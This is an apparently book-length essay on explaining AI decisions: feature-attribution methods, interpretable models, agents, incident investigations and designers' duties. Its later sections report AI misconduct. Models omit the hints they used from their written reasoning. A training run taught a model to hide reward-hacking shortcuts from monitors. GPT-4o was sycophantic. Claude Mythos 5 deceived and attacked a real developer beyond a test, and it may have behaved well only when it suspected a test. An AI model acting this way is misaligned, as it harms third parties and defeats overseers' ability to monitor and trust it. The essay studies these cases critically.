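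Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, each described by twenty features, than about a set of American defendants described by seven. They disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simple model with one weight per feature. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on photographs divided into patches.

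Some of this disagreement is harmless. Certain methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while others divide the difference between the output and a reference output among the inputs, so their answers can differ without either being wrong. But people who use these methods often don't know how to interpret the disagreement. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers were either based on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or "don't know".

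*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with developers setting the amount of agreement. This might help a bank avoid giving customers conflicting explanations of its decisions. However, two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, and a developer who trains away their disagreement loses a sign that one of them may be wrong.

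A dishonest developer can rig an explanation. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with LIME and SHAP, which both test a model on artificial applications. They built models that discriminated against real applicants but detected most of the artificial applications and treated them fairly, so the explanations pointed to harmless factors. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. A regulator who suspects a rigged explanation can audit how the model treats real applicants, which requires no explanation method.

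Even honest, careful use of one method doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for SHAP and every other method with two properties. First, the points given to the facts add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. Second, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each fact, a fact's points depend only on its own effect.

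The problem arises even when a model uses only one input, such as debt. Suppose it estimates a risk of 5% for a reference applicant with no debt and 12% for a woman who owes €10,000, so debt accounts for the difference of 7 percentage points. If the estimated risk rises steadily with debt, owing a little less would lower hers. But if it peaks at €8,000 and then declines, perhaps because people who owe more have usually passed another lender's checks, owing a little less would raise it. Debt accounts for 7 points in both cases, so she can't tell from that figure whether reducing her debt slightly would help.

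The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, as long as they are flexible enough to bend in this way, which ordinary neural networks are. Suppose someone uses the points to judge whether raising a fact would raise or lower the estimate near the applicant. Then:

chance of being right about a falling estimate ≤ 1 − chance of being right about a rising one

Each probability here is for the least favourable model of its kind. A person who is right 80% of the time when the estimate rises is right at most 20% of the time when it falls. They would do just as well by ignoring the points and answering "rising" 80% of the time.

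This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people. But in experiments too, SHAP performed poorly. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and used SHAP to judge which way an input pushed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. The results were close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and other methods that use only inputs similar to the case being explained could do better, but on images every method did about as well as chance.

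They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help the applicant, the bank can raise the income in her file and run the model again, as it would for a counterfactual explanation.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning points to individual facts can fail to explain even extremely simple functions when some of the facts are correlated, but that assigning points to groups of facts can succeed. A bank explaining its model might therefore have to give one number to income, rent and postcode together.

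Most of these experiments are several years old and used small networks, but the theorems apply equally well to today's larger ones, which are at least as flexible. More recent work has looked at whether people can use the explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews the evidence and reports that showing people the importance of each fact, or a counterfactual, improves their decisions little or not at all and doesn't help them predict what a system will do. Explanations designed for a particular task have done better. In a few studies, including one from 2025, they made an answer easier to check, and people followed wrong advice less often.

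Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call LIME's output a rationalisation. They object that if a bank refuses both Steve and Stacey, LIME will give each of them different weights. A neural network really may treat debt differently in two files, so the difference alone is not a defect. It becomes a defect if Steve takes his weights for the bank's general policy, as most people reading such a refusal letter would.

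### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A bank that uses one to explain a loan decision has to check both the original model and the explanation, and the applicant can't know whether the two differ in her case.

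Rudin's argument depends partly on her claim that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict which defendants will be rearrested about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used and whose maker keeps its workings secret. Because anyone can read the rules, people can see that they use sex and can object to it.

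She also has a general reason to expect such results. When the outcome depends largely on things that are not in the data, many different models do about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple. A loan application doesn't record whether the applicant will fall ill or get divorced next year, so finding subtler patterns in it with a neural network would improve predictions little.

The opposite view was common at the time. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) wrote that there is a trade-off between a model's performance and its transparency, but added that understanding a system can help people correct its faults. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022, on subjects including public policy and fraud detection, that found no clear trade-off.

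Even where a bank loses some accuracy by using an interpretable model, the loss may cost it little. Suppose, as before, that the neural network would lead to three fewer bad loans per thousand, and that each bad loan costs the bank €10,000. Using the interpretable model then costs the bank an extra 3 × €10,000 ÷ 1,000 = €30 per loan. In return, the bank could tell every refused applicant exactly how it reached her score.

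A model with a simple form can still be hard to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if hundreds or thousands of facts contribute to a score, nobody can be expected to understand it, even when every weight is visible. In the apartment-pricing experiments, people who could see a short formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. The stronger reason to use a readable model in lending is that applicants and auditors can check and challenge it.

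### Accuracy first?

In medicine, a less accurate model can lead to deaths. The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that it is wrong to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one when nobody understands the underlying causes. In a passage that Buijsman quotes, London warns of harm to patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed". The hospital's network for chest scans missed 4 of every 100 cancers. If the best interpretable model missed 9, using it would let the hospital give patients reasons for their results, but five more of every 100 people with lung cancer would go undiagnosed.

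Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but replies that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to them. A patient's outcome depends on what the doctor decides after seeing the system's output. In one study he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. The system didn't help because people usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates less well with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort with the more accurate system.

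These studies, like the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls, undermine the idea that accuracy is enough. They are weaker evidence that explanations help, since most of the explanations researchers have tested didn't help either. Buijsman answers that those explanations gave people no real understanding, so we learn little from the experiments about what understanding would do. He may be right, but nobody has yet invented explanations that provide it, while a hospital can already run a trial of the system with its own doctors.

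His practical proposal is more persuasive, because it works without an explanation of the model. He wants to use opaque systems for tasks in which their output is not the decision. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests tests that would reduce doubt about a diagnosis, and the doctor decides from the results. One health insurer automatically pays claims that a model scores highly, and employees examine the rest without the model's help.

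The woman's bank could copy the insurer. The network would approve applicants with very low estimates, and an officer who never saw the estimates would decide about everyone else. If the officer refused her, he could give his own reasons. But he would know that the network had not approved her, and might hold that against her. The network would still determine who gets a loan in a minute and who has to persuade an officer. If it approved men more readily than women with the same finances, the unfairness would occur in a step that nobody explains.

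### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that people deserve a justification for the way a system distributes benefits and harms, rather than a post-hoc explanation. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. Post-hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. A justification requires normative reasons, which humans have to work out by moral argument and software cannot generate.

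Their main example is a man called Tom, who needs a kidney. An algorithm has ranked him 57th in a queue of 100. The first fifty patients are all white, in their fifties and in poor health, while the last fifty, including Tom, are all Black, in their twenties and in good health. A list of the inputs that counted most would not tell Tom whether his place was right. To defend it, someone would have to argue from considerations such as need, the chance that a transplant succeeds, and the principle that race should not count.

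They favour interpretable models for critical decisions wherever developers can build them, but doubt that this is possible for images, text, genetic data and health records. They argue that in those cases people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it, much as people trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works.

Babic and colleagues compare justifying a decision to reviewing one on appeal, where judges examine whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what the trial judge was really thinking. But a neural network produces no written opinion to review, so someone at the bank would have to justify the refusal without knowing what the 9% was based on. This justification would not be a false explanation, because it makes no claim about how the model reached its estimate, but it could still be a respectable defence of a decision that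 depended on the applicant's sex. They concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. Hidden discrimination should matter for the same reason, and finding it requires examining the model or its results.

### Tables, images and what lies between

People disagree much less about this once they specify the data. Loan applications, parole files and insurance records are mostly tables in which every column already means something, such as income or number of previous convictions. Rudin's case is strongest for this kind of data. Before buying a neural network, a bank should have to build a good interpretable model and show that it does noticeably worse than the network.

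A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a formula with one weight per pixel would be unreadable and bad at finding cancer in an image. Sound recordings present the same problem. For both kinds of data, London is right, as are Babic and colleagues, that insisting on an interpretable model would usually sacrifice too much accuracy. The hospital should then judge the network by how well doctors perform with it, which Buijsman's evidence suggests may be quite different from how well the network performs alone.

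Babic and colleagues count health records among the data that are too complex for interpretable models, yet they treat estimating diabetes risk from age, weight and body mass index as an easy case for one. Those three facts can come from the same patient's file as the complex data. A developer who wants to use the whole file, including decades of notes and codes, should first find out how much better it predicts than a dozen well-chosen facts.

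Banks face a similar choice when they want to use text, such as the payment descriptions on an applicant's bank statements. A developer could use an opaque model only to turn the text into named facts, such as a monthly rent of €800, and then score those facts with an interpretable model. The opaque model might wrongly label the applicant's payments to her sister as rent, but she would see the €800 rent in her refusal letter and could tell the bank that she owns her home.

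## Explaining what language models and agents do

A loan officer can ask a language model why it labelled the applicant's payments to her sister as rent, and the model will answer in fluent English. Nobody could do that with the bank's scoring network. Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT produce text piece by piece, and many now write out long reasoning before they answer. A company can turn such a model into an agent by giving it tools and a goal. The agent might read a customer's bank statements, query a credit register, and write and send a refusal letter without anyone watching each step. LIME and SHAP are little use for explaining this work, because they divide one score among a fixed list of facts, and an agent's work has no single score or fixed list of facts.

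If a customer complains, the developer can read what the model wrote while working, examine the network's inner workings, or rerun the situation with something changed.

### What the model writes

Suppose a branch manager has added a note to a customer's file saying that the customer is an old friend. The agent recommends the loan, and in its written reasoning it mentions income and debts but not the note. The bank can find out whether the note affected the recommendation by deleting it and running the agent again.

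Anthropic built a study on this idea in April 2025, under the title *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Researchers gave test questions to two models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that the hint had caused the switch, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it:

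disclosure rate = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Claude disclosed the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and R1 did so in 39%. If the bank's agent did no better than Claude, someone reading its reasoning would learn about the friendship in one out of four cases where it decided the loan. TechSpot reports rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on a hint that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system and then gave the answer.

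These questions required little written reasoning, so a model could use the hint without mentioning it. On a problem with many steps, a model may need its own text as working space, and then the text must contain at least part of what produces the answer. The study therefore shows that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but not that written reasoning never contributes to the answer.

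The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on the same question, describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A bank that tested only harmful hints might conclude that its agent discloses nearly everything. Both models in Anthropic's study are nearly two years old, and Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models use such hints less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine.

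A model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer even when nobody has planted a hint in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that call for opposite answers and supporting it with a different argument each time. A bank could test its agent by asking whether the first of two applicants is the riskier one, and then whether the second is. If the agent answers yes both times, at least one of its arguments did not determine the answer, however sensible it sounds. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

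Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning.

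Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end the figure was 36.4%. If the suspicious features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every hundred at the start became 126 by the end:

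at the start: 100 shortcuts, 11 unmentioned and 89 mentioned

at the end: 126 shortcuts, 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. Someone monitoring only the wording would have seen a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was a small run that did not feed into any production model, and the effect could differ in size in a large one. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write while reasoning.

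A well-meaning bank could repeat Google's mistake by penalizing its agent every time it mentioned a customer's postcode. The agent might still use the postcode but write about something else.

The ability to leave things out can also come from sources other than this kind of training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what their reasoning contains. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that visible reasoning is becoming less informative to the people who monitor models.

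### Looking inside the network

If the text can mislead, a developer might prefer to examine the model's computation. Anthropic did this with circuit tracing in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and found that Claude selected a rhyme before beginning the line.

A single node in a language model responds to many unrelated things, so looking at nodes one at a time is not much help. The researchers instead train a second network to imitate the model, designed so that only a few of its parts are active at any moment. Many of these parts, called features, correspond to something people can name, such as a particular city or numbers that end in 6. For one prompt, the researchers then work out how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, which gives them a diagram leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. Because the diagram describes the imitation,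 they must check it against the original model by suppressing a feature there and seeing whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

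When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school:

6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1

3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95

The method Claude describes is a valid way to add and gives the same result, so nobody could discover from the explanation alone that Claude had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but developed its own method because training rewarded correct answers. Nothing in that process makes the explanation match the method. Similarly, a letter refusing a customer might give a sound argument that played no part in the decision.

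Tracing can also confirm what researchers could only infer from the hint study. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude a difficult maths problem with a wrong hint, tracing showed that it worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead there. Its written solution looked like a calculation that had happened to reach that answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe these examples at greater length in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as insight, and the published cases come from the successes. Even in those cases, the diagram captured only part of the calculation, and understanding it took a few hours for prompts of a few dozen words. A loan file with six months of bank statements is hundreds of times longer. Even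 if tracing succeeded as often on loan files, which is optimistic, it would fail to explain the decision in about three out of four complaints.

UK AISI concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that other methods, such as looking inside a model, could not yet fully replace reading its visible reasoning. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internal workings, as one of its outside assessors, so tracing and related methods may at least get more use outside the laboratories that developed them.

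### Reconstructing what happened

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with nearly anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several signals of what makes a good answer. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

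OpenAI's account is also open about the company's decisions. The usual tests had gone well, and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version anyway, a decision it later called wrong. A bank that buys a model should want the same kind of information from its supplier. But OpenAI wrote "we" throughout, so readers did not learn who overruled the testers.

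OpenAI was less certain about the cause, writing that user feedback had "likely" contributed. One way to test this would be to retrain the model without the new signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, but the account reports no such experiment. The explanation may well be right, but it is based on OpenAI's knowledge of what it had changed rather than on a test.

The inquiries into a more serious event in July 2026 had the opposite strengths. UK AISI was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. The models had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. The institute found that agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's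 Claude Mythos 5 used deception to try to compromise the work of a software developer unconnected to the test. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Anthropic ran its own inquiry, and both bodies published on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Arghire (2026) writes in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the conduct severe.

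During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was acting against as "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. This suggests that the model may have innocently mistaken a real person for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to test that explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task the system periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from there. The investigators could therefore replay the episode by recreating the summary from just before Mythos 5 acted against the developer. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 facts, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real, unrelated person or that the model was on the real internet. Then they let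 the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses the model would have received from outside, so nobody was at risk. The investigators ran 25 replays at each even number of added facts from 0 to 16, or 225 for every model they examined.

Separately, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the action was part of its task.

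After the investigators added about four facts to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the action was harmful and outside the task, but it went ahead just as often as before. With all 16 facts in the summary, it continued in all 25 replays. It usually stopped only when the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of those 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate of continuing with that section added could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

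These replays come close to a counterfactual explanation of the model's conduct. More information about the developer would not have changed what Mythos 5 did, but that information plus a plain prohibition usually would have. The innocent explanation looks much weaker because the model acted the same way when it could correctly state that the target was real. The mislabelling in the original summary also cannot fully explain the conduct, because the investigators had removed it before every replay.

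The replays do not isolate the effect of each fact. The investigators picked the facts at random and averaged the results, and they added the prohibition only when all the other facts were present, so its effect on its own is unknown. The results also depended on which question the investigators asked. Several other models also went ahead after answering that they would harm a real person, but for some of them the gap between answer and action nearly vanished when the question was instead whether the developer was real. If a bank asks its agent only one question after a bad decision, the answer could easily mislead it.

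Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when it answered that the developer was not real, and identified 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file that suggested only that the developer used an AI coding assistant, as many people do. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be the intended one, which assumes what the argument is meant to prove. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the surroundings were fake, although it was 2026.

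Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, and all of the errors supported carrying on. The investigators call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. The higher error rate is good evidence against simple incompetence. The fact that every error supported carrying on is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the developer was real, any mistaken conclusion had to be that the developer was simulated, and an investigator is less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion. Repeating the exercise with a simulated target would show whether the errors still supported carrying on.

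To identify the cause, the investigators would have needed detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, which they did not have. They acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, though they say they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning. That reasoning often left out the point that mattered. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which it went ahead included any explicit reasoning about harm.

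The improvement in later models is also hard to explain. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 took the most serious unsanctioned step in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or the newer models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Newer Anthropic models were much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two inquiries disagree about which explanation is right. A company that plans to use a newer model needs to know, because a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in a test offers the company's customers little protection.

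Simulated replays become less useful as models get better at recognising them. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison of replays for this reason. In 89% of runs in the broader scenarios, its output included a claim that the responses it received were fabricated. But such a claim does not prove that a model is in a simulation. The researchers note that OpenAI found its models treating their surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work.

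A fuller account of the flattery or the July misconduct would combine experiments with knowledge of how the developer trained the model, so the developer has to cooperate. UK AISI and Anthropic shared findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records.

### Checking the developer's account of risk

Developers also have to explain what they have done about the dangers they foresee. An outsider cannot check this explanation by running the model again, because the evidence consists of internal tests, records and decisions. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how dangerous its models are and describes its safeguards. A reader can judge whether such a report is well argued, but not whether it leaves something out.

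An earlier set of incidents shows that a developer can miss something even when it tries to be thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of such tests and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

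Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a reasonable check on the method, but Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of these incidents, Anthropic's automated monitor probably would not have raised an alarm, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A reviewer that relies on the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

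In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR also estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster improvement matters for safety because it leaves a developer less time to test each model and respond to the results.

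In a separate review published the same month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone, since progress of this kind is difficult to measure and a company may settle on a cautious estimate or be slow to update it. But nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the figure from the report alone, because the correction depended on data that only Anthropic had.

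The public still cannot check METR's own conclusion very well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers of the assessment have to trust METR about the evidence, as readers of the risk report had to trust Anthropic.

METR owes much of its position to a new arrangement with Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners a banking regulator places inside a large bank. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the METR staff publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

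The comparison is apt for access. An examiner who can read internal messages and question staff is far more likely to find out that a tester objected to a release than someone who reads the published report. But a banking regulator can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR got its access because Anthropic offered it. Legal duties to report risks are separate from this arrangement, and METR cannot enforce them.

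OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope determines what an assessor can investigate, so a group that has agreed to examine a model's internal workings might never see the records of who approved its release. A delay could matter just as much if customers, including banks, were already using the model while waiting for the assessment.

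## Whether designers can be held to explain what they cannot fully understand

A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. A nurse types her symptoms, pulse and blood pressure into a triage program, which sorts patients by urgency using a neural network that the hospital bought from a software vendor. The network puts her chance of needing emergency treatment at 2%, and the hospital sends everyone below 5% to the ordinary waiting room. The doctor on duty looks at the score, talks to her briefly and agrees with it. Three hours later the staff realise she is having a heart attack, and by then part of her heart muscle has died. She survives, and asks why the program gave her 2%.

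The vendor's engineers tell her that they don't know, and that it makes no sense to demand an answer from people who cannot give one. Their defence is a short argument:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. The designer of an opaque model cannot say why it gave a particular output.
3. So the designer has no duty to say why.

Philosophers call the first premise "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. It fits how people treat one another, since nobody blames a paramedic for not being at two accidents at once. The second premise describes neural networks fairly well and may describe future ones better. Sarkar's *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* suggests that explanation may never catch up with the growth of models, and that people may not be able to expect an explanation for every prediction a "brain-scale" model makes.

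If both premises are true, so is the conclusion, but it is narrower than the vendor would like. It concerns only a question asked after the event about one output. It doesn't settle what else the vendor could explain, what the vendor should have done before the sale, or whether the vendor has to pay.

### What the vendor does know

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. Kroll says technologists who claim they cannot understand an algorithm are thinking only of how it works internally. People also chose what the system was for, decided how to measure success and judged it good enough to use, and they can give their reasons. Kroll wants them to say who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. They should also be able to say whether a bad result came from the design they picked or would have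 happened under any design, and how they know that the system meets its requirements in use.

Answering these questions can explain much of what a system does. To train the network, the vendor needed records of past patients labelled urgent or not urgent. Suppose it counted a patient as urgent if a doctor had seen them within ten minutes. Women having heart attacks report nausea or jaw pain more often than men do, and staff at the hospitals where these patients were treated had often failed to recognise what was wrong. The records therefore labelled many of these women as not urgent, and a network that learned from them perfectly would repeat the staff's mistake. An engineer could explain all of this without examining the network's weights. Kroll would call this labelling problem a failure of construct validity, meaning that a measure does not capture what it is supposed to measure.

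But the argument from inability is about a single output. The faulty label makes low scores likely for women like her, but that doesn't show the label lowered her score. The nurse may have mistyped her pulse, for example. Kroll accepts this limit and thinks an individual right to explanation is the wrong remedy anyway, because it overlooks unfairness to groups and gives people little understanding. The woman could fairly reply that she asked about her own score.

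The engineers gave up on her question too early, though. They can change "female" to "male" in her file and run the network again. If the estimate rises to 11%, a man with the same symptoms would not have gone to the waiting room, and that answers much of her question. They still cannot explain how the network combined everything in her file to reach 2%.

Kroll's reply also depends on someone having kept notes. He says information about design decisions is always available, yet he also describes badly documented development as "remarkably common". If the engineer who chose the ten-minute label left years ago and wrote nothing down, the vendor cannot explain the choice. Audit trails, which are running records of such decisions, are one remedy, but *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that accountability also requires a way to question the people responsible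 and the possibility of consequences for them.

Even a complete record may not contain a good reason for a decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, distinguishes tracing how things relate from showing that a decision was justified. The vendor's files might contain a signed approval and a test report with the same date without showing whether the tests included enough women to reveal the problem.

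General-purpose models cause a further difficulty, because Kroll assumes that people build a system for a specific purpose. That is true of the triage network but much less true of a language model that its developer releases for almost any use. If the hospital had adapted such a model for triage, the hospital rather than the developer would have judged it fit for the task and would have to defend that judgement.

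### An inability of one's own making

In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discussed a man who promises to meet someone at six and then goes to a film he knows won't end in time. At five to six he can no longer keep his promise, but it would be strange if going to the film had released him from it.

One could say that he still ought to be there at six, which means rejecting "ought implies can". A more cautious view is that he no longer has a duty to be there, but wronged his friend by going into the cinema. This keeps the principle and moves the duty back to a time when he could have fulfilled it. For the vendor, that time was when it chose a neural network, and for the hospital it was when it signed the contract. Robbins's rule against opaque models for decisions that require reasons would apply at those times.

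Kroll comes close to this view. He calls inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and says that people who apply inadequate technology are guilty of malpractice. He compares them with doctors, whom we punish for work that falls below a reasonable standard of care even though they often cannot foresee how a treatment will turn out.

But people sometimes have a good reason to make themselves unable to do something. If the man had missed his appointment because he stopped to help an injured cyclist, he would have chosen to be late but done nothing wrong. The vendor could offer a similar defence. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 patients with a life-threatening condition, 40 would wait too long under the best interpretable model and 25 under the neural network. By choosing the network, the vendor would have given up the ability to explain scores but spared 15 of those patients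 a dangerous delay.

It would be hard to call that laziness. But the vendor's inability to explain the 2% excuses it only if it can explain why it accepted that inability. To do so, it must have built a good interpretable model, compared it with the network and checked which patients did worse under the network. A company that never made the comparison doesn't know whether it had a good reason to use a system it couldn't fully explain.

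Developers of the largest language models are in a different position, because nobody knows how to build a transparent model with the same abilities. They can still decline to sell their models for uses in which someone will need an explanation of the model's output.

### A replacement duty

The Expert Group proposed records and audits in place of an explanation for models that nobody can explain, much as someone who loses a borrowed book in a fire cannot return it but can buy the owner another copy. Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people have a right to a justification, not an explanation.

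Babic and colleagues give an example close to triage. During a flu outbreak, a hospital commits to treating the sickest patients first, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients are sicker, the hospital can still defend its decisions. If the staff more often fail to notice how sick Black patients are, that defence may fail. The hospital can find out which explanation is true without looking inside a model, so it can meet the duty even if its model is opaque. The duty is still demanding, because Babic and colleagues hold the people behind an unjustified decision blameworthy.

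A substitute for an explanation is adequate only if it serves the same purposes. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* warns that people who cannot understand how an algorithm works cannot meaningfully contest its decisions or obtain redress. Their complaints also act as "fire alarms", and without them the people who run the system lose a way to learn about its mistakes.

How much the woman loses depends on why she asked. If she wants the hospital to protect future patients, a comparison of how often the network fails men and women is more useful than an explanation of her own score. If the nurse mistyped her pulse, records would be enough to show her that. But if the records are correct and changing her sex makes no difference to the estimate, she can learn that the rule was sensible and the network usually reliable, and still not know what went wrong in her case.

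### Paying without explaining

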